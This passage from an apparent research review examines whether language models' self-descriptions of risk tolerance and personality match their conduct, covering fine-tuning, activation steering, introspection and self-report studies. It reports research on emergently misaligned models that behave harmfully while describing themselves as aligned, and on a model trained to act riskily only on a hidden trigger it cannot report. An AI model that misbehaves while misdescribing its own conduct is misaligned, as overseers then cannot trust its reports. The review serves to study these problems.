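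There is good reason to suspect that part of the five-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama comes from questions that don't measure a model's willingness to take risks. One asks which investments the customer owns or has owned. In the 2021 edition of Schwab's *Investor profile questionnaire*, a customer who has owned international funds gets 8 points for this question, which is more than the gap. A language model has never owned a fund, so its answer depends on the sort of investor it plays. Another question gives points for knowing about investments. Among human customers, this knowledge may well go with a willingness to take risks, but a model trained on thousands of finance textbooks can accurately report extensive knowledge and still make cautious choices. Cho and colleagues report significance tests for the individual questions but not the average answers, so we can't tell how much of the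 gap came from these two questions.

Similar total scores can also be misleading. Gemini's and Llama's totals were only 0.32 points apart, but the two models gave significantly different answers to four of the five risk questions. This could not happen if they had the same trait level and every question had the same intercept and loading for both models.

Cho and colleagues also told the models what attitude to risk the investor had. The table shows the average risk scores.

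| Investor in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude stated | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |

When the prompt said "risk-neutral", the five-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama disappeared. This suggests that the two models turn that description into answers in much the same way, but answer as investors with different risk attitudes when the prompt doesn't specify one. Gemini scored about four points lower than both for the same description, so it either interprets "risk-neutral" as more cautious or answers some of the questions differently.

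The answers about time are better evidence of a difference in meaning. When the investor went from risk-averse to risk-seeking, GPT-4o's time score rose from 12.31 to 17.78, Gemini's fell from 18.00 to 10.00, and Llama's barely changed. GPT-4o seems to associate seeking risk with long-term investing, and Gemini with short-term investing. A total score for only the risk questions would not show this difference.

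A formal test of invariance would need more varied data than these. Gemini gave nearly the same answers in all 100 runs, which leaves almost no variation for estimating its loadings. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Placing a self-rating among fixed cases

Survey researchers can correct self-ratings for differences in how people use a scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) ask respondents to rate themselves and then several invented people on the same scale. All respondents read the same descriptions of these people, called anchoring vignettes, so differences in their ratings of the vignettes reflect differences in how they use the scale. The researcher then records where each self-rating falls among that respondent's vignette ratings,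 instead of the number itself.

King and colleagues tried this in parts of China and Mexico, with a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office, but the Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese respondents. One vignette described a man named Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and suffers in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the correction, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher than the Chinese respondents'.

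The two invented models from the start can show how the method would work. Model A rates its own risk tolerance at 67, and it gives 40 to the man who reads every contract twice, 70 to the day trader and 90 to the skydiver. Model B rates itself at 37, and it gives the same three people 10, 40 and 60. Both models place themselves between the careful reader and the trader, so the simplest version of the method treats them as equal. If the ratings are precise enough, a formula gives a more exact position:

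μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Here y is the self-rating, and z₁ and z₂ are the ratings of a low and a high vignette. If the careful reader is the low vignette and the skydiver is the high one, Model A's position is (67 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.54 and Model B's is (37 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.54. The two models have the same position, although their self-ratings differ by 30 points.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is **response consistency**, which means that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the people in the vignettes. Self-presentation would violate this assumption. For example, a model that has learned to call itself careful may give itself 37 but rate everyone else normally, and the correction would then preserve the distortion. Blandfort and Pawar found that models expect less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, which is a reason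 to suspect that models apply a different standard to themselves. King and colleagues advise making the person in the vignette as similar to the respondent as possible in every way except the trait being rated, so vignettes for a language model should probably describe AI assistants at work rather than skydivers.

The second assumption is **vignette equivalence**. Each vignette must represent the same amount of the trait to all respondents, apart from random error, and all respondents must place the vignettes on the same single scale. A difference in what the trait word means to them violates this assumption. If two models rank the vignettes differently, as Models A and B did with the earlier financial and health risk-takers, the method can reveal the disagreement but can't correct for it.

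If all the vignettes were about money, the two models might rank them in the same order. Their corrected scores would then look comparable even though the models disagreed about health. King and colleagues say a corrected self-rating measures only what the vignettes define. A researcher would do better to ask separate questions about financial, medical and other risks, each with its own vignettes, than to anchor a single question about "risk tolerance".

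No study appears to have used anchoring vignettes to correct language models' self-ratings, although half of the necessary data exists for some older models. In *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025), five models scored the risk tolerance of the same fixed investor profiles, and their scores for conservative investors differed widely. Across investors from ten countries, GPT-4o's average scores were between 1.7 and 2.8, Gemini 1.5 Pro's between 4.5 and 6.0, and GPT-4o mini's between 7.0 and 8.4. GPT-4o rated these investors well below Gemini's ratings but scored as more risk-tolerant than Gemini on Schwab's questionnaire, so anchoring might widen the gap between the two models. We can't calculate the corrected gap, because the two studies used different questions and scales, and the models in the finance study didn't rate themselves.

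### Whether strict invariance asks too much

Human surveys often fail tests of invariance, and social scientists use them anyway. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) describe the objection that the strict standard is too demanding, and they describe an index of human values that doesn't meet it. Zhang and Ma also found that even people's answers to one of their two inventories did not divide cleanly into the Big Five. Rejecting every questionnaire with such faults would leave researchers with little to compare.

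Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models workplace and everyday dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature sometimes moved the models' scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. Someone who only wants to know which of two models describes itself as bolder might therefore not need equal intercepts.

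*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes the usual position that researchers can't interpret comparisons of scores until they have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers in ordered categories. This requirement is hard to defend for human surveys, where the trait usually accounts for most of the variation and moderate differences in intercepts may have little effect on the comparison. It is much more reasonable for models, since Meyer and colleagues found that most of the variation in models' answers came from sources other than the trait. A stable ranking of models doesn't show that their scores are comparable, because the response biases in that study were also stable within a questionnaire. Repeated testing could therefore keep ranking the models by how much they favour high numbers.

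A well-made questionnaire can meet this standard. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) tested a new survey across gender, field of study and whether the students' parents had been to university, and the comparative fit index fell by no more than 0.002 at any step. If a questionnaire for models falls short, researchers could drop the items that fail and compare scores on the rest. They would have to choose which items to keep carefully, because Meyer and colleagues could change a model's apparent profile just by choosing between ordinary and reversed items. Keeping equal numbers of both would at least prevent a preference for one end of the scale from being mistaken for boldness.

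## How trained choices turn into a self-description

Questionnaires record a model's self-description but not what produces it. Researchers can investigate the cause by fine-tuning the model to make different choices, or by steering its activations, and then checking whether its self-description changes.

### Training on choices alone

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, and found that the models later described their attitude to risk correctly. The training data contained no labels marking an option as risky and no questions about the model itself. In a typical question, one meme is certain to get 100 likes and another will get either 1,000 or none, and the model picks one by replying with a single letter. The risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a model can't learn to pick it by always choosing the same letter.

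Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained one version to take the risky option and another to take the safe one, and each could then report its own leaning. In preliminary runs, 288 questions were enough to produce this effect. They left out the usual chat formatting because with it the model tended to reply that a language model has no personality. The self-description may therefore be easier to bring out when the model isn't answering as the usual Assistant.

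Bozoukov and colleagues asked their risk-trained Gemma-2-9B to rate itself numerically, to say whether it preferred risk or safety, and to say which way fine-tuning had pushed it in choices between lotteries. It always described itself in line with its training. This perfect score seems meaningful, because models don't seem to call themselves risk-seeking after just any change. When the researchers steered a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with directions taken from training on insecure code, only 10 or 11 per cent of its answers to the risk questions matched a risk-seeking self-description.

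The score is based only on whether answers match. Self-ratings of 60 and 100 could both count as matches, so a perfect score doesn't show how far the ratings moved. The answers do show that training on choices can change whether a model applies "risk" to itself. But the questions were either very general or about lotteries, so the answers don't show whether the model would count careless medical advice as risk-taking.

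### How one direction can change both

Both studies trained an adapter, a small addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In the layer with the adapter, the output becomes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where x is the input, W holds the original weights, A and B are the small matrices that training adjusts, α sets the strength, and r is the adapter's rank. If the rank is 1, A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. Ax is then just one number, so the adapter can only push the output along the direction B, by an amount that depends on the text. For risky choices, a rank-1 adapter in one layer worked as well as rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

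On this task, higher-rank adapters pushed mostly in one direction, although they can push in many. Wang and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added at 40 points, half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar and half in a training question. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line. The researchers then trained a single direction from scratch, without an adapter, and it changed the model's self-description at least as well as the adapter had. Bozoukov and colleagues also replaced their adapter with one direction, built in two ways, and all the answers to the risk questions still matched.

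To see what the direction represents, Wang and colleagues checked which words it makes more likely as output. For the version trained on safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, as well as "clarinet". They propose that Gemma already used a general concept of caution in many tasks, and that training only strengthened it. The model's choices and its self-description would then change together because both draw on that concept.

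Identical training could lead two models to describe themselves differently. If one model's concept of caution is mostly about money and the other's is mostly about avoiding harm, training on the same safe choices might strengthen a different concept in each. No one appears to have tested this.

A model may also have more than one such direction. In the preliminary runs, the direction trained from scratch had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one taken from the adapter. On a different task, in which the model had to work out what a disguised function does, repeated training runs produced directions with little similarity to one another. Two runs on the same model might therefore lead to the same choices but somewhat different self-descriptions.

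The directions are also specific to the behaviour that produced them. Bozoukov and colleagues compared directions for risky choices with directions for insecure code in the same model and found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. With the code directions removed, 92 to 100 per cent of the answers about risk still matched the training. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to activate a general ability to report one's own behaviour.

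### Self-observation or a change of persona

These results may mean that the model detects its new tendency and reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for such a report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. That dependence must not run through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the fact about itself before putting it into words.

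Some models can meet most of these requirements some of the time. Lindsey added activation patterns for particular concepts, such as text in capitals, to Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before writing anything that could have given the concept away. Lindsey had only indirect evidence on the fourth requirement.

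The risk-trained models answer accurately without seeing any of their earlier choices. It is doubtful that their answers meet the other two requirements. In Lindsey's example, a model is asked what it is thinking about while some of its neurons are stimulated to make it say "love". It may answer "love" without recognising anything about its own state. A direction that promotes the word "cautious" could produce a cautious self-description in the same way. The direction might also change the model's choices and its answers separately, so the answers wouldn't depend on the tendency they describe.

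Two further results from Gemma 3 12B are evidence against self-observation. In preliminary tests, the researchers reworded ten questions about the model's attitude to risk to remove the word "you". The direction still affected the answers much as before, in roughly the same layers. The published study also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly but couldn't reliably report that it had a trigger. If it could observe its own tendencies, it should be able to report a conditional one, whereas a general push towards "risky" contains no information about a trigger. Betley and others had more success getting models to report a conditional tendency, so the failure may be due to this model or its training.

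The other reading is that training shifts the model's whole persona. If the Assistant always takes the gamble, it is probably a bold character, and a bold character would call itself bold. This reading fits the persona account by Marks and colleagues and doesn't require the model to have introspective access to its internal states.

Research on harmful behaviour supports the idea that narrow training can shift a persona. Models trained on insecure code can begin to misbehave more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared activations before and after such training and found several features corresponding to misaligned personas. Of these, a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the broader misbehaviour.

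Models' self-descriptions often shift along with their misbehaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. The table gives averages across the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

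| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Harmfulness and self-rated misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. But after retraining on correct trivia, the models' self-ratings recovered much more than their behaviour did. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The harmfulness score is based on the worst of ten replies to each question, so occasional misbehaviour can raise it. Even so, a model that could observe its own tendencies should have reported more of the harmful behaviour that remained.

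The persona reading doesn't fit some cases either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned AI at least 96 per cent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, these versions gave at least one harmful reply to 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the questions respectively.

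The same split appeared when the models had to recognise their own replies. Each version was shown one of its real replies beside an invented alternative and had to choose which it was more likely to write. The version trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful replies 99 per cent of the time. The version trained on insecure code picked its own very harmful replies only 14 per cent of the time, but its harmless ones 97 per cent of the time. So training can change a model's conduct broadly without giving it a matching self-description. The persona reading still explains more of the evidence than self-observation does, but only if a persona's self-description can differ from its conduct.

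Training a model directly on facts about itself doesn't fully solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of question. The training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that, while processing a prompt, a model can represent its answer to that prompt but never how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

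### Steering conduct and self-description separately

If one internal tendency produced both a model's choices and its self-description, steering that tendency should change both. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by building a direction for risk-taking in nine ways, which fall into four groups.

| Source of the direction | Methods | What the risk-seeking side contains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 2 | An order to take maximum risks, or a stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy |
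| The model's own choices | 2 | No descriptive text, only game rounds in which the model itself tends to take more risk |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 3 | Clauses about gambling, investing, dangerous sports and so on; clauses about thrill-seeking; or the model's replies while playing a bold character |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Someone open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm, with no mention of risk, described as a whole or assembled from five separate trait directions |

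The experiments tested each direction in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Two games measured conduct. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides in advance how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the player loses it if the balloon bursts, and the bursting point is unknown. Self-descriptions came from a 44-item Big Five inventory, scored for the profile typical of human risk-takers, and from Blais and Weber's 30 questions about risky activities.

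Kocielnik and colleagues didn't sample answers. They calculated scores from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. For the card game, the score was

log [P(k > 16) / P(k ≤ 16)]

where k is the number of cards. They steered the model towards risk and then away from it by the same amount, and took the difference between the two scores as the effect. Each amount was scaled to how much the model's activations normally vary along that direction. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and differed from the average effect of random directions by more than 3.5 of their standard deviations. The table gives median effects in those standard deviations.

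| Source of the direction | Effect on play | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 on the inventory, 33.4 on the risk questions |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions of a person changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 cases, where a case is one method, model and questionnaire. They did not change play in any of 40 cases. Directions from the model's own choices changed play in all 16 cases but affected self-descriptions only weakly and inconsistently. Only game instructions regularly changed both play (11 of 16 cases) and self-descriptions (24 of 32).

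The game instructions affected play mostly through surface cues. A direction that contrasted turning over many cards with turning over few, without mentioning risk, moved play by 2.9 log-odds, while the direction built from an order to take maximum risks moved it by only 1.9. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such cues from every direction. Directions built from the game instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on play, which was too small to count at any strength they tried. Turning over more cards is a way of taking risk in this game, so the removal may also have removed some genuine risk-taking. However, directions built from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect after the same removal.

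Steering may have been too weak for trait descriptions to affect conduct, so the researchers also put the same texts into the prompt, which typically moved the models eleven times as far. Trait descriptions then had some effect on how the models played, but still mostly changed how they described themselves. Play accounted for about 15 per cent of the combined effect on play and self-description, compared with 51 per cent for game instructions.

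Part of the change in self-description may be a change in how the models use the rating scale. Directions for larger quantities moved the inventory score by 0.11 to 0.29, which overlaps with the 0.15 to 0.44 for directions meant to change risk-taking. The inventory has 16 reversed items, which limits this problem, but the risk questionnaire has none. With the cues removed, including those for scale use, the risk-taking directions kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-description, so scale use is unlikely to explain all of it.

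The directions that changed play were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description, and steering can move play and self-description in opposite ways. These models are therefore unlikely to have a single risk tolerance that determines both.

### Why fine-tuning and steering give different answers

Fine-tuning models on choices changed their self-descriptions, but steering them with directions derived from their own choices hardly did, so the two kinds of experiment seem at first to conflict.

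The most likely reason is that the fine-tuning data covered a wider range of choices. It included many scenarios with a risky and a safe option, so strengthening a general concept of risk would help with all of them. Kocielnik and colleagues instead built each own-choice direction from rounds of a single game, and these directions barely worked in the other game. They probably capture something closer to "turn over more cards" than to "take more risks". A model with accurate self-knowledge would have no reason to rate itself more likely to go skydiving after such a change. The small effect on self-description is therefore weaker evidence against self-observation than it first seems.

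The questions also differed. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" is easily answered with the word that the fine-tuned direction promotes, while a Big Five inventory never mentions risk. The models differed too, since both fine-tuning studies used Gemma for risky choices and the steering study didn't. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning strengthens a link between conduct and self-description that is weak in the original model.

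Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning the four steered models on the varied choices and then giving them both games and both questionnaires. If the fine-tuned models changed their answers to one-word questions but not to the questionnaires, the wording of the questions would explain much of the earlier result. If training on card choices alone changed play but not self-description, the variety of the training data would be the better explanation.

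### Where the four models differ

Qwen was far easier to steer than Ministral. Across the different methods, the effects on card play had a standard deviation of 1.60 log-odds in Qwen and 0.16 in Ministral. But random directions also moved Qwen more. Once Kocielnik and colleagues adjusted for this, the largest difference between any two models was less than twofold. Without the adjustment, Qwen's concept of risk would seem to influence its choices much more than Ministral's does.

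The models were much more alike in which directions resembled each other. The source of the directions explained 60 per cent of the variation in how similar the directions were, while the model explained less than 1 per cent.

The models differed in how much a change in behavior carried over to self-description. The table shows this for directions from one of the two own-choice methods, in the same units as before. A positive number means the self-description moved the same way as the behavior.

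| Model | Card choices: inventory | Card choices: risk questions | Balloon choices: inventory | Balloon choices: risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.9 | −3.1 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| OLMo | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama | −0.4 | −4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Ministral | 6.5 | 15.0 | 0.8 | −3.4 |

Pushing Ministral towards bolder card play made it describe itself as much more risk-taking, while the same kind of push made Llama describe itself as slightly less so. This difference disappeared with balloon choices and with the other own-choice method, which gave Ministral only 1.6 and 0.1 for card choices. It therefore seems to depend more on how the researchers built the direction than on what either model means by risk.

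A second, more consistent difference was in the answers about risky activities. Directions for thrill-seeking and for the combined Big Five profile moved the inventory score towards risk in all four models. They also moved the answers about risky activities towards risk in Llama and Ministral, by at least 6.6 standard deviations. In Qwen and OLMo, those answers barely moved towards risk or moved away from it. Being a thrill-seeker may therefore imply a greater willingness to gamble or go rafting for Llama and Ministral but not for Qwen and OLMo. The adjustment for how easily each model moves worked poorly on this questionnaire, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable, but rescaling can't explain why some effects went the opposite way.

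### A direct test with matched conduct

To test for a difference in meaning, researchers could train two model families on the same choices, confirm that they behave alike, and then compare how they describe themselves and others. The training choices need to favor some kinds of risk over others, because two families trained to take every kind should both rate their risk tolerance as high, whatever each meant by "risk". For example, researchers could train one version of each family to take risks with money and avoid them with health, and another version to do the reverse.

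Suppose a model's self-rating is

R = s + t(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the shares of risky choices it makes about money and health, w₁ and w₂ are the weights it gives them, and s and t are the shift and stretch in its use of the scale. If the first version takes 80 per cent of money risks and 20 per cent of health risks, and the second does the reverse, the difference between their ratings is

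R₁ − R₂ = 0.6t(w₁ − w₂)

The shift cancels out, and the stretch changes only the size of the difference. If both versions use the scale in the same way, the sign of the difference shows which domain counts for more in that family's use of "risk tolerance". The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on money and on health | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
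| Use of the scale | No shift | No shift | 20 points lower |
| Self-rating when bold with money | 68 | 38 | 48 |
| Self-rating when bold with health | 32 | 62 | 12 |
| Difference | 36 | −24 | 36 |

As in the earlier example with three models, the reversed order in Family B suggests a difference in meaning, while A and C differ only in how they use the scale.

Before collecting any self-ratings, the researchers would have to confirm that the two families behave alike. Transfer between the card and balloon games was poor, so they can't rely on the training format. They would need new tasks about money and health, some with open-ended answers or several steps, and tasks in domains missing from the training, such as deleting files or challenging an authority. Equal averages aren't enough, because Sun and colleagues separate how strongly a model reacts as perceived danger rises from how bold it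 is overall, and the families should match on both.

A finding of "no significant difference" could mean that the test was too small, so the researchers should set in advance how large a gap they will accept. For example, with 1,000 independent tasks per domain and about 80 per cent risky choices, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two models would extend about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the families didn't match at first, the researchers could adjust the amount of training, as long as they chose the final versions only by how the models behaved. They would also need to train each version several times, because separate runs can produce different internal directions.

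Each model would then rate its own risk tolerance, rate vignettes of AI agents with the two trained profiles, and predict how often it would take the risk in new money and health tasks. Blandfort and Pawar's questions about AI agents in general would be a useful control. The opposite profiles strengthen this control, because predictions based on a general idea of how AI systems behave can't be correct for both versions.

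The models should also rate the vignettes before training, in case training changes their standards. Weckauff and colleagues found that their misaligned models rated other models' harmless replies as more harmful than they were, and harmful replies as less harmful. A changed persona could cause this, but so could a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale.

| Likely cause if conduct matches | Self-ratings | Ratings of the vignettes | Predictions of own choices |
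|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning | The families order their two versions differently | The families order the two profiles differently in the same way | Accurate in both families |
| Difference in scale use | Same order, but different levels or spread | Same order, with the same difference in level or spread | Accurate in both families |
| Self-presentation | One family rates itself as safer than agents with the same conduct | The families agree | Often too cautious |
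| Poor access to own tendencies | Ratings don't follow the trained profile | The families agree | No better than predictions for AI agents in general |

If model families behave alike and make accurate predictions, a difference in meaning would therefore show up as a reversal in both kinds of rating. The researchers would also have to ask the models how dangerous each act seems, to rule out a disagreement about the dangers themselves. If the families agreed about the dangers and their vignette ratings were reversed before training, they must already have understood "risk tolerance" differently. A reversal that appeared only after training would mean that training on the same choices had led them to different meanings.

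## What a self-description tells a reader about conduct

Nobody has yet run that matched experiment, but several studies have compared what models say about themselves with what they do. Although these studies can't isolate what each model means by a trait word, they give readers some idea of how far to trust a self-description and, when one misleads, whether differences in meaning are a likely reason.

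### Self-ratings and observed behaviour in 25 models

Personality questionnaires written for people may fail with language models just because models vary in ways those questionnaires don't measure. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. In 240 of them, the model rated a statement from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 described a situation and offered four replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

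Contreras then looked for statements whose scores rose and fell together across models, and found five groups that accounted for 100 of the 240:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: keeping to the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated answers
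- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

The same groups appeared in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each, so the questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal checks.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 replies. One request was for restaurant recommendations, which a model could answer with firm opinions or a neutral list. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on five statements, one per trait, and three model judges rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

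| Trait | Self-ratings and people's ratings | Self-ratings and judges' ratings | People's and judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average of 0.09 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings limits values in the first column to a maximum of between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so it can't explain an average this low.

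People's ratings of guardedness were more reliable than their ratings of any other trait and agreed well with the judges' ratings, so the models did differ in how guarded they seemed. But the models' self-ratings did not predict those differences. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 2 standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above.

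Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation about 71 per cent of the highest that the noise allows, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words in a model's replies (0.12) and more strongly with how often the model offered further help (0.35), so the models may have been reporting a habit of adding extras rather than the length of their answers.

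For responsiveness, self-ratings matched the judges' ratings much better than they matched people's (0.53 versus 0.18). Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain this gap. Perhaps language models share an idea of what a responsive answer looks like that people only partly hold. That would mean models and people understand the word differently, and would suggest that models largely agree with one another. But the gap only just reached statistical significance, in a single test, so it is worth following up but too weak to count as a finding.

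Contreras ranked the models on each trait twice, first by the 60 items about situations and then by the statements about the same trait. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at least one of the two formats must be a poor measure of what the models do. The behaviour sample is also narrow. Its twenty chat requests cannot test, for example, whether a model is careful about deleting files.

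### When self-descriptions do predict conduct

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, and they have predicted models' actions no better. *The Personality Illusion* compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks such as a risky card game. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about the share expected by chance.

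A person's stated intention to do one specific thing is a much better guide, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether this also holds for models. They gave 11 models four tasks:

- the Columbia Card Task, in which turning over more cards is riskier
- moral dilemmas, where the model could change its answer after hearing someone disagree
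- factual questions, where it rated its confidence and then reviewed the rating
- a word-sorting test for stereotypes

Before each task, a model answered either a Big Five inventory or questions about its policy for that task, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and collected about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. They calculated the correlation between the two within each model and averaged the results across models. A positive average correlation means the behaviour followed the stated policy.

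| Task and question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cards: intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Changing an answer under pressure: intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Confidence in facts: attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes: intention to be unbiased | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five inventory did not help predict behaviour in either setting, as even the best trait for each task had a correlation of 0.07 or less. Specific questions did much better, but for social pressure this advantage disappeared when the self-report was no longer in the conversation. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever gave in to the other person's opinion when the conversation included their own statements about independent judgement. They gave in between 75 and 100 per cent of the time in a new conversation, so the questionnaire had worked as an instruction. Over all the tasks, only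 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations.

For stereotypes, stronger stated intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped sorting. Neither the sorting nor this relationship changed much between conversations. A self-description can therefore be stable and specific but still consistently mislead readers about conduct.

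How well a model's self-description predicts its conduct also depends on the form of the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measures how often a model gives in when a user disputes its correct answers to exam questions. The model has to estimate this rate for each academic subject, and its prediction is scored on how well it ranks the subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject, which scores zero because it contains no ranking. The table shows how well different kinds of prediction matched the measured behaviour on average.

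| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's choice between two situations, from descriptions | 0.22 |
| The model's estimate for itself, with the exact test questions in view | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, with the exact test questions in view | 0.35 |
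| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A reader therefore learns more from a comparison between two situations than from a direct estimate. But the model's self-knowledge seems to add very little, because other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own did. Even when the researchers gave a model its own past results, an outside model made better use of the same record (0.28 compared with 0.19). Newer and larger models were not clearly better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

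A model's stated values can also match its conduct better when it is allowed not to choose between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between two at a time. They then compared each ranking with one based on the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings usually matched much better when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the value comparisons and the researchers left those answers out. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The models used these options in at least 48 per cent of the comparisons, so many of the firm answers in a forced-choice test may not reflect a real preference.

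When the models could avoid a decision in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because many of them mostly answered "depends". The values a model is willing to rank therefore correlate with its decisions only when it has to choose. In actual use, a model can often avoid choosing, for instance by asking the user a question.

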